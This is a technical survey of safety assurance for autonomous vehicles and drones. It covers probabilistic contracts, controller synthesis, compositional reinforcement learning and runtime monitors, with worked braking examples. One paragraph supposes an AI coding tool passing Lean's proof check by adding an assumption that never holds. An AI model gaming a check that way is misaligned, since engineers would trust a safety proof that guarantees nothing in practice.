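The gain matches what weak merge predicts. With 53% of scenes covered by proofs, each simulation counts for 2.14 scenes, and the upper bound on the failure probability falls from 0.39% to 0.19%. Showing a 99.9% probability of success would take 6,905 scenes without a failure. At the study's simulation speeds, this would take about 32 hours for the complete drone, or 15 hours with the proofs, not counting the time to write them.

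The drone may have been an easy case, because the governors stop the approach 2.2 m before the safety limit and the satellite position can be wrong by up to 1.5 m in poor reception. A design with a thinner margin would have produced some failures, and the study does not show how the comparison would have turned out for such a design.

### What the bounds take on trust

Both studies treat the sensor guarantees as certain. If the radar's and the laser's guarantees each held in only 99% of the runs to which they apply, perception would be accurate in at least 98% of the covered runs. The bound for the car would then fall from 94.59% to about 93.9%.

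The drone's bound is higher and therefore more sensitive to contract violations. If the two position systems and the motors each meet their contracts in 99.9% of the covered flights, the bound falls from 99.81% to about 99.65%, which removes most of the advantage over testing the complete drone. A supplier's guarantee therefore has to be much more reliable than the claim it supports. Demonstrating even 99.9% reliability at 99.9% confidence would take each supplier 6,905 trials without a failure.

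Because the analysis assumes only 99% for the car's brakes, the engineers cannot show that the car keeps its distance in more than 99% of runs, however long they test perception. Supporting that assumption would take little testing, since 688 braking trials without a failure are enough for 99% at 99.9% confidence.

The contracts also have assumptions, and a run that violates any of them counts as a success. The braking contract assumes that the car starts from rest, that neither car exceeds a low top speed, and that the car ahead never slows by more than 0.9 speed units per step. If the car ahead hits a barrier and stops dead, it violates the last assumption, so a collision with it would not count against the system. The assurance case does not estimate how often the assumptions hold. If they held in 98% of drives, the union bound would give a lower bound of 92.59% on the share of drives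 in which the car keeps its distance.

The model's physics is equally simple, with a fixed braking rate and a gap that changes at each step by exactly the difference in speed. These equations make the proof possible, but they don't account for worn tyres or hills.

Vin and colleagues wrote several of the braking proofs by hand and call some of them highly non-trivial. The last step, which derives the car's requirement from the component contracts, uses nonlinear arithmetic, for which no algorithm can settle every case. Lean can only check components written in a small subset of Scenic, which includes arithmetic, rounding, minimum and maximum, and is enough for a median filter but not for a neural network.

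An AI coding tool could take over much of this work. Lean checks every step in the same way whoever wrote it, so a machine-written proof is as reliable as a handwritten one for the statement it proves. The risk is that a tool free to edit the contract as well as the proof could pass Lean's check by adding an assumption that never holds in practice. An engineer who writes a proof by hand has to work through each assumption and may notice an unrealistic one. With a coding tool, the engineers should settle the contract before the tool writes the proof, then review every assumption in the finished assurance case. They also depend on the translation from Scenic to Lean, since a proof about a wrongly translated filter is useless.

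### Theories of probabilistic contracts

In their study of the taxiing aircraft, Pinto and colleagues listed probabilistic contracts among the tools engineers still needed. A component such as an object recogniser may never meet its requirement perfectly, and with an ordinary contract engineers can only record that it fails.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) lets a component satisfy a contract to a level α and lets one contract refine another to a level γ, which depends on how much of the first guarantee lies inside the second. From these two levels, engineers can compute a level β at which the component satisfies the second contract. For example, suppose a radar meets its own contract in 98% of runs, and meets that contract but misses the car's requirement in at most 1% of runs. By the union bound, the radar then meets the requirement in at least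 97% of runs. ScenicProver accepts a refinement only if it holds for every run, so it could not use a radar contract that falls slightly short of the car's requirement. In the 2008 model, both contracts must use the same probability distribution for any inputs they share, since the levels would otherwise refer to different conditions.

More recent work includes *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* by Hampus and Nyberg (2024). Vin and colleagues describe its formulation as similar to their own, but say it deals mainly with abstract theory and does not explain how to gather evidence for a contract or prove a refinement.

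These approaches attach a probability to a contract that each run either satisfies or breaks. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, instead put probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee. Their example is a radio link with three parts:

- The sender has a collision with a probability below 0.1.
- If collisions have a probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
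- If the message is broadcast with a probability of at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with a probability of at least 0.7.

Together these show that the message arrives with a probability of at least 0.7. No failure probabilities need to be subtracted, because each figure already accounts for upstream failures. An engineer could write a similar perception contract, such as one stating that the controller keeps the car safe in 99.9% of runs if perception errs at most 2% of the time. Each component is harder to analyze this way, because it must meet its guarantee whenever the permitted errors occur.

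The components in this theory are probabilistic automata, state machines whose transitions are partly random and partly left open. Their probabilities may depend on unknown parameters, such as the level of interference, which stay the same throughout a run and can affect several components at once. Engineers must show that each statement holds for every permitted parameter value, which is computationally hard. Mertens and colleagues therefore add a rule for determining, from the components, whether the system's success probability never falls or never rises as a parameter increases. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching a certain state is (1 − *p*) × *q* + 0.1 × *p*. This never falls as *q* rises, so engineers who need a lower bound only have to check the smallest permitted value of *q*.

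*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the rules for combining components to probabilities that are known only to lie in a range and may change from step to step. The rules remain sound if the set of possible probabilities has no gaps and the choice at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. Mertens and colleagues show that the rules do not carry over directly to three other settings.

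An analysis of a single component can miss cases if the set of failure probabilities it allows has gaps. For example, if a sensor's failure probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on what another component is doing, it can average 0.5 when the sensor is seen in isolation. An analysis of the sensor that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 does not cover that case.

A similar problem arises if each probability has one fixed value in each joint state of the system. When one component is analyzed alone, the other's state is hidden, so a probability that depends on it appears to vary with the history of the run.

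The third problem comes from the common shortcut of multiplying the endpoints of probability ranges to get ranges for joint events. Suppose two sensors each fail with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut puts the probability of every combination of failure and success between 0.16 and 0.36, so it permits a model in which both fail with probability 0.34, both work with probability 0.34, and each of the mixed cases has probability 0.16. Each sensor then fails half the time, but the two tend to fail together, which independent failures could not produce. Analyses of the individual sensors do not cover such a model. Mertens and colleagues replace the shortcut with a composition method that allows only joint probabilities the components can generate.

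These theoretical results assume that the model's probabilities or ranges are given. In practice, engineers would estimate the ranges from tests, each with its own confidence, and would have to combine those confidences as well. For an automaton with 1,000 estimated ranges, a total confidence of 99% would require 99.999% confidence in each range.

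## Synthesising controllers part by part

Engineers use contracts, tests and proofs to check whether an existing controller meets its specification. In synthesis, a program constructs the controller from the specification. This is harder than checking, because the program has to find a suitable response to everything the environment might do.

Suppose at each step a pedestrian either waits or steps into the road, and the car then either drives on or brakes. Checking one controller over three steps takes at most eight runs, one for each sequence of moves by the pedestrian. But a controller sets a command for each of 14 possible histories (two after one step, four after two and eight after three), so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible controllers. Over ten steps, there are 1,024 runs to check and about 10⁶¹⁶ possible controllers.

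The controller must also respond before it knows what comes next. An engineer might ask for a warning light that comes on at the start of a run if and only if a pedestrian will step out later. No controller can meet this requirement, even though anyone looking at a recorded run can tell what the light should have done.

Engineers can check a controller against two requirements separately, and if it passes both checks, it satisfies both. Synthesising a separate controller for each requirement doesn't guarantee that either controller will satisfy both. For example, one controller could make a car keep its distance from obstacles by never moving, while another could get the car to its destination by ignoring obstacles.

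### Synthesis from temporal logic

*Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes a two-stage classical method for linear temporal logic, which has operators such as *always* and *eventually*. A tool first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a state machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the formula holds. The tool then solves a game in which the environment chooses inputs and the controller chooses commands. The controller wins if the automaton accepts the run, so any winning strategy is a correct controller.

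The automaton is the main reason synthesis takes so much computation. Model checking can use a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess how the run will continue, but synthesis generally needs a deterministic one because a controller has to act without guessing. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) notes that the size of the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion for a formula of length n = 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Many practical formulas give much smaller automata, but the synthesis problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth on every formula.

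Each added requirement can multiply the automaton's size. Suppose a car must stop within three seconds of a red light, and its control loop runs ten times a second. The automaton has to count up to 30 steps, so it needs about 30 states. Four independent deadlines of that length give up to 810,000 (30⁴) combinations, and the tool has to pair each combination with every state of the car and the road.

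### A cheaper fragment

In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues avoid the doubly exponential step by restricting the specification to GR(1), the fragment described earlier. The synthesised controller must make certain system conditions recur forever, provided that certain environment conditions do. For example, if the road ahead clears again and again, the car must move again and again.

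The solver works backwards through the game. If the car must keep a distance of at least 2 m, the solver starts with all the states that meet this condition. It removes every state from which the environment can force the car out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From each state that is left, the controller can keep the required distance forever. Recurring conditions require three such loops, one inside another. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) reports that the number of backward steps is quadratic, but that a single step can take a long time.

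*A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives a time bound proportional to

*n* × *m* × |Σ|²,

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of recurring conditions for the environment and the system, and |Σ| is the number of states. Another recurring condition therefore adds little, but another variable can add a lot. If a car-following game has 100 values for the gap and 50 for each car's speed, it has 250,000 states, whose square is about 6 × 10¹⁰. A third car with its own gap and speed multiplies the states by 5,000 and the bound by 25 million.

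In *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Timed Systems*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli reduce the computing resources this requires by storing sets of states as formulas, as symbolic model checkers do, but the method does not help in the worst case.

Distances and speeds also have to be reduced to finite sets of values, usually with a grid. In a doctoral thesis, Mallik observes that these grids scale poorly to larger systems, and computes fine grids only where a coarse one is not enough. In *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem avoid the grid by using a solver for formulas about integers and real numbers.

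### Propose, test and repair

Engineers who have a simulator but no suitable game model can search for a controller by trial and error. They propose parameters or a policy, which is a rule that maps each observation to a command, and look for runs in which it fails. They then repair it and repeat the search. The cost is

number of candidates × cost of the campaign for each candidate.

The 4,603 half-minute runs that show 99.9% success take 38 hours, so a full campaign for each of 200 candidates would take about 320 days on one machine. Most candidates don't need a full campaign. If 199 of the 200 each fail in 5% of runs, engineers can reject each after an average of 20 runs, and all 199 in about 33 hours.

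The surviving candidate then needs a fresh set of test runs, because testing many candidates makes it more likely that a poor one passes by chance. If 100 candidates each succeed in just under 99.9% of runs, each has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 runs, and the chance that at least one does is 63%.

A good counterexample can eliminate many candidates at once. Suppose the braking system described earlier starts with a trigger of 40 m. A simulated car at 20 m/s stops too close to the obstacle, and the engineers calculate that it needed 45.33 m, which rules out every lower trigger. Another run, in which the sensor reads 1 m too high, raises the minimum to 46.33 m. With a neural network, engineers can't tell from one crash which of the thousands of weights to change. A repair can also break cases that used to work, so they have to rerun the old counterexamples after each change.

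Reinforcement learning automates the repair. A program tries actions in the simulator and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. If the only reward is for finishing the task, an untrained policy will rarely get any on a long task, so the program has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the policy has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through each room. It would cross five rooms in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training can start in any room, the policy needs about 20 attempts per room, or 100 in total, to succeed once in each.

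Rewards for getting closer to the goal provide more feedback, but they can also lead the policy into a nearby dead end. When a car crashes after 500 steps, the program also has to determine which of the 500 commands caused the crash.

Ivanov and colleagues compared the two approaches on their simulated race car. They trained single networks with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer, five times each, to drive a whole track from lidar readings. None safely completed a lap. Separate controllers for 90-degree and 120-degree turns, with 32 neurons per layer, learned quickly. The car mirrors these controllers for left turns and uses the 90-degree one on straights. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked for the whole track.

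### Subtasks with required success rates

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give every subtask a contract consisting of a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required success probability. From any entry state, the subtask's policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with at least the required probability.

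Suppose a task has five subtasks, each required to succeed with 99% probability. By the union bound, their failure probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the whole task succeeds at least 95% of the time. This holds only if every exit state of each subtask is an entry state of the next. If 10% of runs leave the second subtask in a state where the third has no guarantee, the bound falls to 85%. When the exit and entry states do match, multiplying the probabilities gives a slightly higher bound of 95.1%. This doesn't require failures to be independent, because each 99% guarantee applies from every entry state, however the system reached it.

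Neary and colleagues choose the required probabilities automatically:

1. An optimiser finds the lowest set of requirements with which some route through the subtasks meets the overall target.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the subtask that is furthest below its requirement.
3. The program runs the new policy 300 times to estimate its success probability.
4. If a subtask has used up its training budget, the optimiser treats the estimate as the best that the subtask can achieve, and recalculates the requirements.

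The test case was a labyrinth with 12 subtasks, where the system had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 95%. Some rooms contained lava, and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The optimiser first chose the shortest route, through the lava rooms, which required about 97% success in the upper one. After 800,000 training steps in total, the policy for that room had reached its training limit with only 88% success. No route through the room could then meet the 95% target, so the optimiser switched to five subtasks that avoid the lava, requiring 99% success on each, and these met the target.

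Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues call this an unfair comparison because their method starts with knowledge of the entry and exit states. The count also excludes the test runs. At least 40% of the training was on the route the system abandoned.

The evidence for the 95% figure is weaker than the theorem behind it. The theorem requires each success probability to hold from every entry state, but the tests average over randomly chosen ones. A policy that works from 99 entry states and always fails from the hundredth scores about 99%, but if the previous policy always ends in that hundredth state, the whole task always fails. The sample is also small, since even 300 runs without a failure show only that the success probability is at least 98.5%, at 99% confidence.

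The labyrinth has 1,600 states, few enough for an exact solver to compute the best policy. Neary and colleagues also tested the method in a physics simulator, where a policy rolls a ball through a labyrinth. The state there is continuous, which makes an exact solution harder. The method again started with the lava route and then switched routes.

For a vehicle that observes only part of its surroundings, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) also requires that the policy can recognise from its observations when it has reached an exit state, which ends the subtask, or that an external mechanism signals this.

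### Certificates along a task graph

Engineers can replace the test runs with a proof for each subtask. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each policy together with a certificate, a function *V* that assigns a number to every state. The certificate has to meet these conditions:

- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
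- *V* is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number above 1.
- Until the system reaches its target, *V* stays above some fixed positive value, and its expected value falls by at least a factor γ at each step.

Since *V* starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. If λ is 100, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. The steady fall also ensures that the system eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the certificate.

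The 2023 paper tightens the limit on the failure probability to γᴺ/λ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps in which *V* could rise from 1 to λ. If λ = 100 and *V* can rise by at most 0.5 per step, then *N* = 198. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls from 1% to 0.14%.

To combine subtasks, the algorithm builds a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks. It works forward from the start, recording the highest probability it can prove of reaching each region safely. It doesn't train subtasks that begin in a region whose recorded probability is already below the overall target. Each subtask ends in exactly the region where the next begins, so the handovers are safe.

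Žikelić and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid of rooms, where random noise disturbed each move. The agent had to get from the bottom left room to the top right one without touching a wall. The earlier method, trained on the whole task, produced no guarantee. When the task was divided into subtasks, each with a four-hour limit, the algorithm found a route in three steps.

| Step | Proven success of the step | Proven success so far |
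|---|---|---|
| Up one room | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Right two rooms | 61.5% | 44.5% |
| Up one room | 74.5% | 33.0% |

A guaranteed success rate of 33% is far too low for a vehicle. None of the plotted runs touched a wall, so the true success rate may be much higher than the guarantee. Guaranteeing 95% over three subtasks would require about 98.3% on each, but the best bound for any subtask was 75.1%.

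The method also handles fewer kinds of specification than GR(1). It covers tasks in which the system must reach regions in sequence, with alternatives, while avoiding others, but not tasks in which something must recur forever.

### The price of certainty

Ivanov and colleagues proved that their race car completes every segment safely from anywhere in its entry region, so the probability of failure doesn't grow with the length of the track. The proof took far more computing than the training tests. They divided each turn's entry region into 1,000 pieces, and verifying a piece took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. All four turns took about 36,500 hours in total, which would be 19 days on an 80-core machine if each piece used one core.

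Much of this time was needed because the controller runs only every tenth of a second, so it may detect up to 0.25 m late that the car has entered a new segment. Without that uncertainty, each turn needed only 20 pieces, and the total time fell by a factor of 175, to about 208 hours.

The entry region is also small. For the lidar controller, the algorithm found one that is 8 cm wide and allows only one speed, 2.4 m/s. Allowing varying speeds or other traffic would require a larger region.

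A safe handover may also depend on perfect perception. Watson and colleagues built a controller that, given the car's true position, ends each segment with the car pointing in the direction the next one requires. It can then drive any sequence of segments safely, but this guarantee does not cover cases where a neural network misjudges the position.

### Several controllers with partial information

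In these experiments, only one policy acts at a time. Synthesis becomes much harder when several controllers act at once and each sees only part of the environment, as when two robots watch different corridors and cannot communicate. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, proved this problem undecidable for linear temporal logic, which means no algorithm can determine, for every specification, whether two such controllers exist.

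Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* shows that distributed synthesis is undecidable exactly when the system contains an information fork. A fork occurs when two controllers that are yet to be designed each receive information from the environment that the other can't fully work out. If one of two robots sends everything it sees to the other, there is no fork and an algorithm can solve the problem. Fixing one controller's program can also remove a fork, because only controllers that are yet to be designed can form one.

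Even without a fork, synthesis can be extremely slow. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Synthesizing Distributed Systems*, describe a chain of controllers along which information flows one way. Synthesis for such a chain is decidable but nonelementary, which means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time.

Engineers can still look for controllers with limited memory. There are finitely many pairs of controllers with at most ten internal states each, and a model checker can test every pair. If none works, a larger pair might, but in general no algorithm can decide whether one exists.

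### When the local contracts are wrong

Giving each controller its own contract makes synthesis easier, but the contracts can rule out a solution that works for the whole system. In the braking system with a 50 m trigger and a required gap of 2 m, the perception error and the stopping distance can total at most 48 m. Suppose engineers allot 1 m to perception and 47 m to the vehicle. The best available camera overestimates by up to 3 m, so it violates its contract. But the car stops within 43.33 m, so the total is at most 46.33 m, which is within the 48 m limit.

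*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) deals with how to divide a system's specification into such local contracts, using the refinement and composition rules described earlier. These rules give a sufficient but not necessary condition, so a system may still meet its specification when a part breaks its contract, as the camera does here.

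When only one component is missing, engineers can compute the quotient to avoid giving that component an unnecessarily strict contract. Narter and colleagues' emergency-braking example starts from a vehicle that follows speed commands to within 0.5 m/s. Its speed in metres per second must never exceed the obstacle distance in metres minus 1, and in clear traffic it must reach 1.5 m/s again and again. The supervisor therefore only needs to keep its commands at or below the distance minus 1.5 and, in clear traffic, to command at least 2 m/s again and again. With an obstacle 5 m away, it may command up to 3.5 m/s. A synthesis tool could work from these conditions without including the vehicle's speed in the game.

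When several components are still open, engineers can renegotiate the contracts:

1. Try to synthesise each component against its current contract.
2. If one fails, keep the counterexample, such as a starting state from which it crashes or an image that produces a 3 m error.
3. Check whether the whole system can tolerate the failure, or whether another component can compensate for it.
4. Loosen one contract, tighten the other, and repeat the synthesis only for the components whose contracts have become stricter or that had failed.

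For the braking system, the engineers could allow perception 4 m and the vehicle 44 m, and both components would pass. In the labyrinth, the optimiser similarly dropped the requirement on the lava room and placed new ones on the rooms along the other route.

Ivanov and colleagues adjust entry regions in the same way. If a simulated car starts at a point and crashes, the entry region must exclude that point. If the car starts at one point and safely enters the next segment at another, a region that includes the first point must also include the second, even if it has to grow.

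Neary and colleagues guarantee that their renegotiation loop stops, because every subtask has a limited training budget, but it may stop without a solution. In that case, the subtasks could not reach the target within those budgets, but longer training or a different division of the task might still succeed.

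## When an assumption fails or a component changes

The contracts for the braking system assume a dry road, on which the car stops within 43.33 m. On the wet road considered earlier, where the brakes slow it at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 m to stop. With the trigger set at 50 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

Yet every component met its contract. Perception reported the distance correctly, the controller braked as soon as the reading reached 50 m, and the vehicle guaranteed its stopping distance only on a dry road. If the system's contract had covered wet roads, a refinement check would have failed at design time, because nothing would have guaranteed the dry road that the vehicle's contract assumes. The engineers instead made "dry road" an assumption of the whole system, so the safety proof applies only when the road is dry.

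A crash can also happen because a component breaks its guarantee, or because nobody wrote the requirement that would have prevented it. The recorded trace shows which of these caused it.

| Cause | Example | Assumptions | Guarantees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken guarantee | On a dry road, perception reads 8 m too high, so the car brakes only 42 m from the obstacle | All hold | Perception's fails | Repair perception |
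| Broken assumption | The road is wet | The vehicle's fails | No component breaks its contract | Drive more slowly, or design for wet roads |
| Missing requirement | The car stops in time, but a truck hits it from behind | All hold | All hold | Add a requirement about traffic behind |

A monitor built from the contracts can't detect a missing requirement, because it produces no violation. Engineers learn about the gap from accidents and near misses. A broken assumption doesn't always cause harm. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s on the same wet road stops within 17.5 m.

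### What a monitor can observe

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates. The assumption that the car travels at no more than 20 m/s is easy to check with a speedometer. The assumption that the road is dry is harder to check, because a rain sensor detects water on the windscreen rather than the road, and the car can measure tyre grip only when it brakes, accelerates or turns. Perception's guarantee is also hard to check, because it refers to the true distance, which the car can only estimate. A monitor can compare the camera with the radar, but it will miss any error that both share.

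Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that some properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to evaluate while the system is running. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners said they could see the learned model only as a black box, in some cases because of intellectual property. Five had trouble defining suitable measures to monitor, particularly because it was unclear how a model's confidence relates to whether it is right.

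*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, rather than by how well it detects inputs that differ from the training data, which is the goal of many monitors. A network may handle an unusual image correctly and misjudge an ordinary one. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) accounts for the detector's effect on the vehicle by choosing its settings together with those of a camera-based braking system. This reduced risk, which combines the severity and frequency of failures, by 42.3% compared with a baseline that used equivalent computing resources.

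### Delays, false alarms and fallbacks

An alarm helps only if the car can still respond safely. On the wet road, with a perception error of up to 1 m, the car can keep its 2 m gap by raising the trigger distance to 63 m or slowing to 17.4 m/s. If the camera's contract covers distances only up to 60 m, the car has to slow down.

Suppose the monitor needs 2 s to recognise a wet road, and the car then slows at 2 m/s². It travels 40 m before the alarm and another 24 m while slowing. The safety proof doesn't apply over those 64 m. A monitor that measures grip during an emergency stop would detect the wet road too late, because the car would already be braking as hard as it can.

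Faster detection usually means more false alarms. A monitor that checks the road once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but it would delay detection by another 2 s, in which the vehicle travels 40 m. It would remove fewer if a splash of water caused sensor errors for several seconds. The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Slowing by 2.6 m/s does little harm, whereas an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

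In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller normally drives, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified one when necessary. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes adapting this design to neural controllers. The fallback needs its own contract, which must hold in the state where the fallback takes over and under the conditions that triggered the switch. Full braking verified only at a deceleration of 6 m/s² is not a valid fallback for a wet road. Zheng and colleagues also describe shielding, which rejects or changes individual unsafe commands and leaves the main controller in charge.

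### Learning when to raise an alarm

Engineers often can't write down the conditions in which a black-box system fails, but a program can learn to predict failures from simulations. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applied a framework by Torfah and colleagues to a car that had to avoid a parked one:

1. Simulate the scenario and record what the car can observe.
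2. Label each short window of observations according to whether a collision follows a fixed number of steps later.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label.
4. Run the tree as a monitor in the simulator, braking whenever it raises an alarm, and use the results for further training.

The prediction must come early enough for the fallback to work. A car at 20 m/s has to start braking 2.3 s before it would reach the obstacle on a dry road, and 3.1 s before on a wet one. A monitor that predicts 2.5 s ahead would therefore give enough warning only on the dry road.

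Cluitmans counts late alarms separately and measures how often the monitor raises an alarm and how often the car still violates its specification. Engineers need both rates, because a monitor that always raises an alarm prevents every violation by never letting the car drive. In simple scenarios, the trees led to very few violations and a stable alarm rate. In more complex scenarios, they overfitted and raised far too many alarms, even though no scenario contained more than two cars.

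A monitor can also choose among several controllers before resorting to the fallback. In Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, each controller *c* has a vector of weights θ, and the monitor estimates its probability of violating the specification as

σ(θ · ξ),

where ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, such as the weather and time of day, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The monitor learns the weights by running controllers in different contexts and recording violations. It then picks the controller with the lowest estimate, or the fallback if it can't trust any of them.

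Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the most that the monitor's choice can raise the probability of a violation, in any context, compared with the choice of the best monitor of the same kind. Even with low regret, a car is unsafe in fog if every available controller is dangerous there and there is no fallback. The bound also assumes that the logistic formula is correct. If brightness is the only context variable, the formula's estimate can only rise or only fall as brightness increases, so it can't describe a controller that works by day and at night but fails at dusk. In two simulated driving scenarios, the method improved both safety and performance over monitors that ignored context.

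### Contract monitors on a simulated highway

If engineers monitor every component's contract, they can also look for the cause of a crash. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, tried this on InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving agent, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser drove on a three-lane highway with two other cars nearby. The main contracts were:

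- **System:** the car never hits a car ahead.
- **Environment:** a braking car that starts in a safe state stays in one, and other cars don't cut in dangerously close.
- **Agent:** the car brakes whenever the nearest car ahead is within its braking distance plus 1 m.
- **Perception, within the agent:** every other car is in the estimated lane, and the distance error is at most 2 m.
- **Control, within the agent:** the car brakes whenever the estimated positions indicate danger.

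The tool OCRA checked in a few seconds that the lower contracts together imply the system contract. Because the environment has its own contracts, a broken assumption is detected in the same way as a faulty component. For example, a slippery road could violate the contract about braking cars, though only after the car had started to brake. Most of these monitors need the true positions of the other cars, which are available in a simulator but not in a real car, so the method is better suited to debugging than to raising alarms on the road.

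Goyal and colleagues simulated 144 traffic situations, each in two kinds of weather. The 288 runs took about 22 hours, and 62 of them ended in a crash. For each crash, they checked which contracts failed during the last uninterrupted period of danger before impact.

| Contracts broken just before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Agent, perception and control | 51 |
| Agent and perception | 5 |
| Agent and control | 1 |
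| Perception only | 2 |
| None | 3 |

The three crashes without a violation exposed a mistake in the test setup. Another car had hit InterFuser's car from behind and dragged it along, and the crash check counted this as a collision with a car ahead.

The monitors narrowed the fault to just one component, perception or control, in only eight of the 62 crashes. Goyal and colleagues then divided control into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision step, which brakes if that distance is too short. Both failed in 41 of the 52 crashes that involved control. The study used InterFuser's own failures and injected no known faults, so it can't show how often the monitors identify the right component.

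The monitors also found that the agent broke its braking contract in 151 runs, at least 89 (59%) of which did not end in a crash. These violations are useful for debugging, but they make the contract a poor predictor of crashes.

The warnings also came late. Full braking begun during the final period of danger could have prevented only one of the 62 crashes. One reason is that the contract signals danger only 1 m before it is too late to brake, and a car at 20 m/s covers that distance in 0.05 seconds. InterFuser also detects cars only up to 20 m ahead, while stopping from 20 m/s takes more than 43 m at the assumed braking rate of 4.6 m/s². Goyal and colleagues call that rate an "eyeballed" average from the literature. Stronger brakes could have prevented more of the crashes.

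They found no environment violations in the final periods of danger and concluded that their assumptions about the environment were correct. But these periods start too late to support that conclusion. If another car cuts in so close that braking can't help, the environment breaks its contract in the step before the period begins. The contract that rules out such sudden jumps into danger failed in 146 of the 288 runs. Some crashes listed in the table under perception or control may therefore have started with a manoeuvre that made a collision unavoidable.

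*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) checks in every run whether the car met its requirement and whether the run followed the intended scenario. A crash in the intended scenario is an ordinary test failure, but a crash in any other situation may also mean that the model used to generate the scenarios is too imprecise.

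### From the simulator to the test track

A monitor that works in simulation may still fail on the road if the simulator is wrong. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* measured the difference between simulation and real driving for a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of a Californian test track from laser scans and photographs. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. The car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, and it failed to do so in about 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases.

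They then chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe. A real car running the Apollo driving software completed 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

The car violated the limit in five of the eight runs of unsafe cases and kept its distance in 14 of the 15 runs of safe ones, which gives the 62.5% and 93.3% quoted earlier. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%, even if the runs were independent.

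The one unsafe run among the "safe" cases matters because simulation classed 98% of all cases as safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe in reality, the overall failure rate would be about 8%, four times the simulated rate. The true rate is probably lower, since ten of the 15 runs repeated cases that were only marginally safe.

Repeated track runs of the same case also differed widely. In one case, the simulated car came within 4.8 m of the pedestrian, but on the track the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of the variation arose because a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand after a countdown. The researchers therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and used them to simulate each run five times.

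Researchers compared a car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in position or timing and counts a metre and a second equally. The average distance between real and simulated paths was between 5.1 and 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees from simulation to transfer to the real car. The result applies to one simulator and one manoeuvre in 2020.

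Contracts let engineers look for such errors one component at a time. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² but the real ones slow it at only 5.5 m/s². A braking test would show that the car needs 46.4 m to stop instead of 43.33 m. The engineers can update the vehicle's contract with the new figure and calculate that a 50 m trigger and a 1 m perception error still leave a gap of 2.6 m. They can also run the camera network on images from the track and compare its errors with those in simulation.

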